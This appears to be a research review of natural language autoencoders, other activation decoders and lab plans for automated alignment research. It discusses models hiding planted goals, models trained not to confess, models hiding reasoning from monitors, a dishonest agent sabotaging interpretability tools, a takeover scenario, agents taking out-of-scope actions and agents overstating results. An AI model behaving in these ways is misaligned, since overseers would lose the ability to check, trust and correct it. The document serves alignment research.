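NLAs are well suited to measuring $g - l$, the gain from a better explainer minus the loss from a harder subject, because the explainer and subject grow together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, which suggests that $l$ is larger. But it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained useful information, which suggests the opposite. The three NLAs differed in training steps and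 compute. The researchers say this isn't a controlled comparison, and nobody has yet published one.

### What reading costs

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B's NLA took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each:

$$1.5 \times 24 \times 16 = 576 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That is about 15% of the 3,844 hours that Anthropic estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. If the chips ran at half their peak speed and Gemma 3 27B trained on 8 trillion tokens, about as many as Gemma 2 9B, the NLA took less than 0.1% of Gemma 3 27B's training compute, not counting the warm start. The NLA covers only one layer, and training one for each of the model's 62 layers would take about 5%.

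Using an NLA takes far more compute than using an SAE. Describing one activation takes about 500 output tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million. At Claude Opus's list price of $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $125. Doing the same for a 100,000-token transcript from an AI agent would cost $1,250. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA on every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a model this way throughout its training.

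Because the verbalizer has the same architecture as the subject model, describing a token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as generating it, whatever the model's size, so a lab can describe only a small sample of tokens. That sample can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes said outright that it suspected a test, but the NLA measured less suspicion than the model had voiced, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell near those remarks.

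Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the number of output tokens needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With 64 tokens per average, 10,000 tokens of transcript would take about 78,000 output tokens instead of 5 million. This worked well for signs that a model was making something up, which were spread over the whole invented passage, but badly for Taboo's secret word, which was mostly readable at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it.

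### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argued that NLAs are rewarded for descriptions that identify an activation, even if they explain it wrongly. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half or replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to shift the reconstruction.

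They contrast this with intervention, where researchers change an activation and check whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic replaced the "Texas" features in its Dallas circuit, for example, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

In one intervention by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, so it usually gave even ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice but say this doesn't show that it was a belief about rewards. That distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict or prevent a behaviour. Their more serious objection is to the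 advice to use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then check them another way. There is often no other way to check for hidden goals and unspoken suspicions, which are the cases where NLAs are most needed.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the idea on one released NLA, for a 7-billion-parameter model. The test ran two descriptions through the reconstructor and checked which reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The true description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with a description written for a different conversation. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the true one was closer only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

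All of the false claims were about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it, so the experiment didn't directly test claims about a model's plans. The sample was also small. Still, the verbalizer learned to write for the reconstructor, which compared each description with the actual activation, something a person can't do. Denamganaï suggests training verbalizers against similar but false descriptions, so that a description has to rule something out.

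### Blind spots in specialised readers

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training a new decoder on each new model, an obvious way to keep up, can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, and trained decoders called activation oracles on activations from different copies. For one group of models, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret word.

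A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had kept the information but learned not to output it. This is plausibly because the word was present in every training activation but irrelevant to almost every training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller in models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, though every oracle did worse on those models.

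A hidden goal that influenced everything a model did would be the same sort of constant background. NLAs could have a similar weakness, because a reconstructor could learn to add a constant feature to every activation even when the text doesn't mention it, and training would then not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. That didn't happen in Anthropic's audit, where mentions of reward models became more common as the NLA trained.

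The alternative is to train one decoder on the original model and reuse it on fine-tuned copies, which is also cheaper. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit itself, and reports that existing verbalizers, applied to twelve Taboo models without retraining, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters worked nearly as well on lightly fine-tuned copies, with a noticeable drop only for the largest. They also subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's and used the NLA to describe the difference. This revealed most of the secret words, but it was worse than the best existing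 methods at detecting models that had become misaligned after narrow training, such as on bad medical advice.

### Better training, and too much of it

In a November 2026 paper, Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make NLAs more accurate, using Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. This NLA beat the standard one on most of their tests and made fewer false claims about the text. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

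Scores rose on every test over the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA got better at naming secret words and at noticing concepts that the researchers had injected into Qwen3-8B, but worse at reporting how the model had solved a maths problem. Reconstruction, which the FVE measures, kept improving throughout. A lab that used the FVE to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with an NLA that is worse for auditing.

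Some kinds of information may not be in the activations at all. Bazzani and Mossing collected multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly, some because of a misleading hint and some for other reasons. The judge had to tell from an NLA description whether the hint had caused the error. Neither their changes nor longer training improved the score much after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

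### Decoders against the plain transcript

A decoder adds something only if it reveals more than a careful reader could get from the transcript. Many published tests don't check this. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that standard benchmarks for activation decoders can be solved without access to the subject model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their tests too, and that they used the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

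Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so its activations held information that it couldn't state when asked. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An auditor of a small model would therefore do better to have a stronger model read the text. Auditors of the strongest model don't have that option, so Qwen3-8B's use of its own activations is the closer analogy for audits at the frontier. But nobody has shown that a frontier model's activations hold as much information that it can't state.

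In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a broader test. Their system samples a model's answers to many prompts, most of them from real users, flags surprising behaviour, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the range of numbers returned by a function call as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

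Claude Opus 4.8 then saw only the original transcript and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a list of active SAE latents. None of these tools improved its predictions for either subject model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

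The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6%. This may explain why decoders do so much better on models with planted secrets. A secret word stands out because it has no reason to be there, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually something any reader can see in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also re-examined four of Anthropic's NLA case studies, including the Russian replies, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

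The test covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt. Decoders might be more useful for states it leaves out, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues still consider the result a bad sign for those harder cases, because the tools failed where researchers could check the answer.

### Whether a model is its own best explainer

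The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model can explain its own internals better than another model can. If this is true, developers of the most capable model would already have the best explainer for it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe SAE latents from Llama 3.1 8B, using existing labels as the right answers. They then tested the models on latents held out from training and on ordinary activations, which were unlike anything in training.

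| Explainer | Match with existing labels (0–100) | Score on ordinary activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after learning to translate the subject's activations into its own | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without that step | 63.9 | 12.6 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one at explaining the smaller model's ordinary activations. Similarity to the model being explained seems to matter more than capability, which also explains why that model's predecessor did as well as the model itself. Llama 3.1 8B also needed less data to learn to explain itself than Qwen3-8B needed to learn to explain it. With 0.8% of the training latents, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%. In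 other experiments, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of changing its own activations or removing hints from its prompts better than Llama 3.1 8B did after the same training.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations isn't introspection, because the model already processes activations in that format, while any other model has to learn to translate them first. The advantage helps interpretability keep pace whatever its cause, because a developer always has a copy of its newest model. But the paper's explanation implies that the model has no special knowledge of itself beyond the activations it receives.

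The evidence is more mixed when models explain their behaviour without being given any activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer, even when that model is stronger. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their output is, no better than they guessed other models' temperatures. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

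Their training offers another way for explanations to keep pace with the models being explained. Qwen3-8B learned from investigations by Opus, a far stronger model, but models at the frontier have no far stronger model to learn from. The researchers therefore also had Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, investigate its own behaviour and train on the results. Both trained models predicted the effects of prompt edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained models' behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

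## Plans for automated alignment research that depend on the answer

Several AI companies plan to have AI do much of the research on aligning later generations of AI. People will then have to decide whether to trust the AI doing that research. Interpretability is one of the few ways to check a model that doesn't depend on its behavior in situations it may recognize as tests, but companies differ in how much they now rely on it.

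### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lays out the plan:

1. Train an AI alignment researcher of roughly human level, with other AI systems helping to judge work that people find hard to evaluate.
2. Validate it by automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internals. The second search was the job of automated interpretability.
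3. Stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch the worst kinds of misalignment.
4. Use vast amounts of compute to scale up the researcher's work, and align superintelligence step by step.

Interpretability therefore had to work before step 4, on a model about as capable as the people studying it. Two months earlier, GPT-4 had produced mostly poor explanations of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. If interpretability had failed, the team would still have had behavioural tests, but those are weak evidence about a model that might be deceptive. OpenAI said that if it couldn't become very confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help others plan, but it didn't promise to hold back the automated researcher.

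OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more. If the total grew tenfold by 2027, the pledge would equal 2% of it. The announcement didn't say how much of the pledged compute would go to interpretability.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The Blaze, citing TechCrunch, reported that the team never received the promised compute, that this kept it from doing its job, and that several members resigned, including Leike. The team never had an automated researcher to vet, so it could not test its interpretability methods in the way it had planned.

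### OpenAI's current plan

OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it said it had a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's 2023 plan was for a system that specialized in alignment, whereas the new one would work on deep learning in general. OpenAI argues that such a system can also do alignment research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI that builds its own successors will make a breakthrough in alignment, but that many safety experts fear the process.

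In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that researchers probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, he thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet for checking its models has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to train on the content of that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

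Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down. When a model solves a problem without writing, its reasoning happens entirely in its activations, and only methods that read its internals can follow it.

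OpenAI is therefore working on monitors with direct access to a model's internals, which are closely related to probes and activation decoders. Pachocki doesn't expect them to fully explain a model. He compares the study of AI to neuroscience, where researchers have learned about many small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the whole system does. His plan depends more on monitoring that people can trust than on high coverage, and he expects general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Auditors may use interpretability tools, as Anthropic's do, but interpretability is no longer a separate item, as it was in 2023.

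OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. An explanation that arrived after release, as Anthropic's map of Claude 3 Sonnet did, would come too late to meet this requirement.

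OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if the checks fail. It has already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after an incident in which its agents took out-of-scope actions involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives interpretability a more prominent role. Amodei wants a scan that reveals a model's problems, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most of them by 2027. Its researchers already use interpretability in audits before release. Leike's plan needs one automated researcher that people can trust, and interpretability would provide part of the evidence for trusting it.

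Anthropic may need that evidence soon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, thinks it already has. Because the threshold is about the speed of progress, Anthropic could cross it without understanding its models well.

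In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that uncertainty about alignment makes it necessary to avoid letting AI develop its own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has the more modest goal of answering particular safety questions, and Nanda recommends using interpretability alongside other imperfect checks. On this view, interpretability needs to catch some of the problems that other methods miss, but it doesn't have to certify the first automated researchers. If it catches none, the other methods remain in place.

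### Which has to come first

These plans have an ordering problem. AI researchers are supposed to improve interpretability, but people need good interpretability to decide whether to rely on them. The process could work like this:

1. People build the first tools with help from weaker models.
2. They use these tools to vet the first automated researcher.
3. If it passes, it builds better tools.
4. People use the better tools to vet its more capable successor, and so on.

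Let $c_n$ be the capability of the $n$-th automated researcher, and let $u_{n-1}$ be the capability of the strongest model that people can vet with the tools they have when it arrives. They can safely rely on the new researcher only if

$$u_{n-1} \geq c_n$$

If capability grows by a factor $s$ per generation and the reach of the tools grows by a factor $r$, the safety margin is

$$\frac{u_{n-1}}{c_n} = \frac{u_0}{c_1}\left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^{n-1}$$

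Suppose the first tools could vet a model four times as capable as the first automated researcher, and that each generation triples the researcher's capability but only doubles the capability the tools can vet. The ratio of the tools' limit to the researcher's capability falls from 4 to 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and then 0.8, so the tools work for four generations and fail on the fifth. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale that measures both quantities. The lab might not notice the failure, because the tools would find nothing wrong with the fifth model, just as they would find nothing wrong with a trustworthy one.

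If the first interpretability tools aren't good enough to check the first automated researcher, a fast rate of improvement doesn't help, because there is no trusted researcher to improve them. The best evidence so far on whether the tools are good enough comes from audits of models with planted faults. Those audits went well when the models weren't trying to hide the faults. But on AuditBench, where models had been trained not to confess, agents succeeded only about half the time, and the best tools didn't look inside the model.

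The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028 and Amodei's 2025 bet implied reliable diagnosis in 2030 at the earliest. Pfau forecast automated interpretability research between 2027 and 2030. That range starts early enough to help, but most of it falls after OpenAI's target date.

Labs can loosen the ordering by using work from AI researchers they don't yet trust, if they can check it. An untrusted agent could propose a thousand new probes, and a program could score each one on models with planted secrets. The tools would then improve before anyone had to rely on the agent's honesty. The main weakness is that a dishonest agent could build a tool that passes every test on planted secrets but misses the mechanism the agent wants to hide.

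### Carlsmith's argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe automation is very important and has a real chance of success, though it could fail in many ways. He thinks it is important because alignment may require more expert thinking than people can supply in time, especially if AI progress speeds up. His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He sees obstacles in evaluating the work, in AIs that scheme against their developers, and in shortages of time and resources.

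Carlsmith would start with empirical research, where experiments provide feedback, and use the results to make progress on harder conceptual questions. Interpretability involves both kinds of work. An experiment can show whether a latent predicts what a model will do, but deciding which units to explain, or what would count as understanding a plan, is conceptual work.

In a discussion, Carlsmith restates an objection about how developers would train such a system. To get an AI to do research that takes months, they would probably give it a long-term goal, such as earning lasting human approval. The AI would then produce good-looking work until it could take over and secure that approval for itself. This would be good enough for many kinds of work, but not for alignment, because developers can't penalise a takeover after it has happened.

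Carlsmith grants that current training methods might be inadequate for almost any sophisticated cognitive work, including capabilities research. But in that case AI wouldn't speed up model building much either, so people would have more time. The problem is more serious if the methods fail only for alignment. Even then, it is less serious for interpretability work that a program can score, because developers can penalise a probe that misses a planted secret without waiting for a real takeover.

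Another objection is that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. It has objective measures, ultimately revenue and the output of chips and electricity, whereas people have to judge alignment and may judge it wrongly. Developers can also recover from a failed training run, but perhaps not from releasing a misaligned superintelligence. If these differences are inherent to the two problems, more effort won't remove them. Starting with empirical work narrows the gap, because it gives some alignment research objective measures too.

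Bowkis and colleagues explain why the gap doesn't close entirely. Before deploying an advanced AI, a lab needs a well-calibrated overall assessment showing low risk. The lab can't safely put the AI in situations where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to study proxies such as honesty. There are no clear criteria for choosing the right proxies, and human judgement on this task is systematically flawed. Interpretability doesn't avoid this problem by inspecting the model directly, because researchers test interpretability tools on planted secrets, which are also proxies.

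Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in allocating resources between research directions. If they are right, people would find it hard to check an AI's decision about how much of a lab's research should go to interpretability.

### Whether AI builds models faster than it reads them

Even if the process is safe, interpretation will fall behind if AI speeds up model building more than it speeds up interpretation. Most of the recent evidence is about model building. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the latest measurements from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR analysed figures from OpenAI on the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, and lower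 is better.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on delegated two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| The same for four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-defined tasks | 1 (its historical rate) | 1.9 |
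| Yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 0.156 (since February 2026) |

Each of these increases could overstate how much AI is helping. OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents, so part of the gain may come from choosing better tasks. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%, and "led" means it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

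METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

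*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, may have caused Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models had just arrived and coding agents were too weak to explain the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the drop in OpenAI's loss is consistent with two years of human pretraining research taking effect at once, helped by spare compute. If so, the drop is largely a one-time gain, and interpretability researchers have to catch up with a single large step instead of a permanently faster rate.

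Agents are much weaker at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI asked recent models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. In that method, which the models had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents also overstated their results. But this was only one test of one method, so it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

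There is less comparable evidence for interpretability. Leike's late-2025 poll of alignment managers implied a speed-up of at least 1.1 to 1.3 times. In OpenAI's more recent survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of 60 with agents matches a team of 100 without them, the speed-up is about 1.7 times, well above Leike's figures. But the surveys were conducted months apart at different companies and used slightly different questions. Better tools could account for the entire difference.

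The kind of task probably matters more than the field. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing software that runs finished models. Interpretability also has easy and hard parts. Agents can run hundreds of experiments on a latent, but they often misread the results, and OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' research judgement. Model builders have an advantage because they can see from a falling loss or a rising benchmark score that a change worked, even if the agent's explanation of it is wrong.

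Faster research also creates more work for the people who check it. OpenAI published a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, but interpretability has nothing like a proof checker for most of its conclusions.

### Lower loss and the amount to explain

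Faster progress in building models makes it harder for interpretation to keep pace only if the new models contain more to explain. Lower loss is indirect evidence that they do. Under the quantization hypothesis, loss falls as $n^{-0.083}$, where $n$ is the number of chunks of knowledge or skill that a model has learned. A 10% fall in loss would then require about 3.6 times as many chunks.

But a model might lower its loss by replacing many special rules with a few general ones, which could leave less to explain. OpenAI's figures also come from a fixed sample of its own code, so they give little evidence of what its models have learned outside that code.

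Pretraining loss can also stay the same while a model changes a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. What o3 learned that way also needs explaining, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it.

The growth model shows why better training methods matter. Suppose new methods let a developer get as much from compute $C$ as it would previously have got from $eC$. The number of items to explain then grows as $(eC)^a$, while the cost of explaining each item still depends on the model's actual size. The compute share becomes

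$$\text{compute share} \propto \frac{(eC)^{a} \times C^{b}}{C} = e^{a}\, C^{\,a+b-1}$$

Even if training compute doesn't change, methods that are ten times more efficient raise the share about 3.2-fold when $a = 0.5$ and 25-fold when $a = 1.4$. AI that speeds up algorithmic research can therefore make interpretation fall behind even when $a + b = 1$. Better methods might also make dictionaries and decoders more efficient to train, which would offset some of the increase.

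### Waiting for understanding to catch up

Pachocki thinks that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. According to Kaplan, Pachocki also proposed in November that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. If labs did this, progress in understanding models would determine how fast they could build new ones.

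Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit, since loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic's other concern is that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so capabilities might jump once the limit lifted.

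The labs would also need a milestone for understanding. The rate at which auditors find planted behaviours would be better than FVE or the number of labelled latents, since a lab can raise either of those without understanding much more. Different labs could also run the same auditing test, but it wouldn't cover kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

A pause doesn't give interpretation more compute either, unless a lab decides to reallocate it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. The chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
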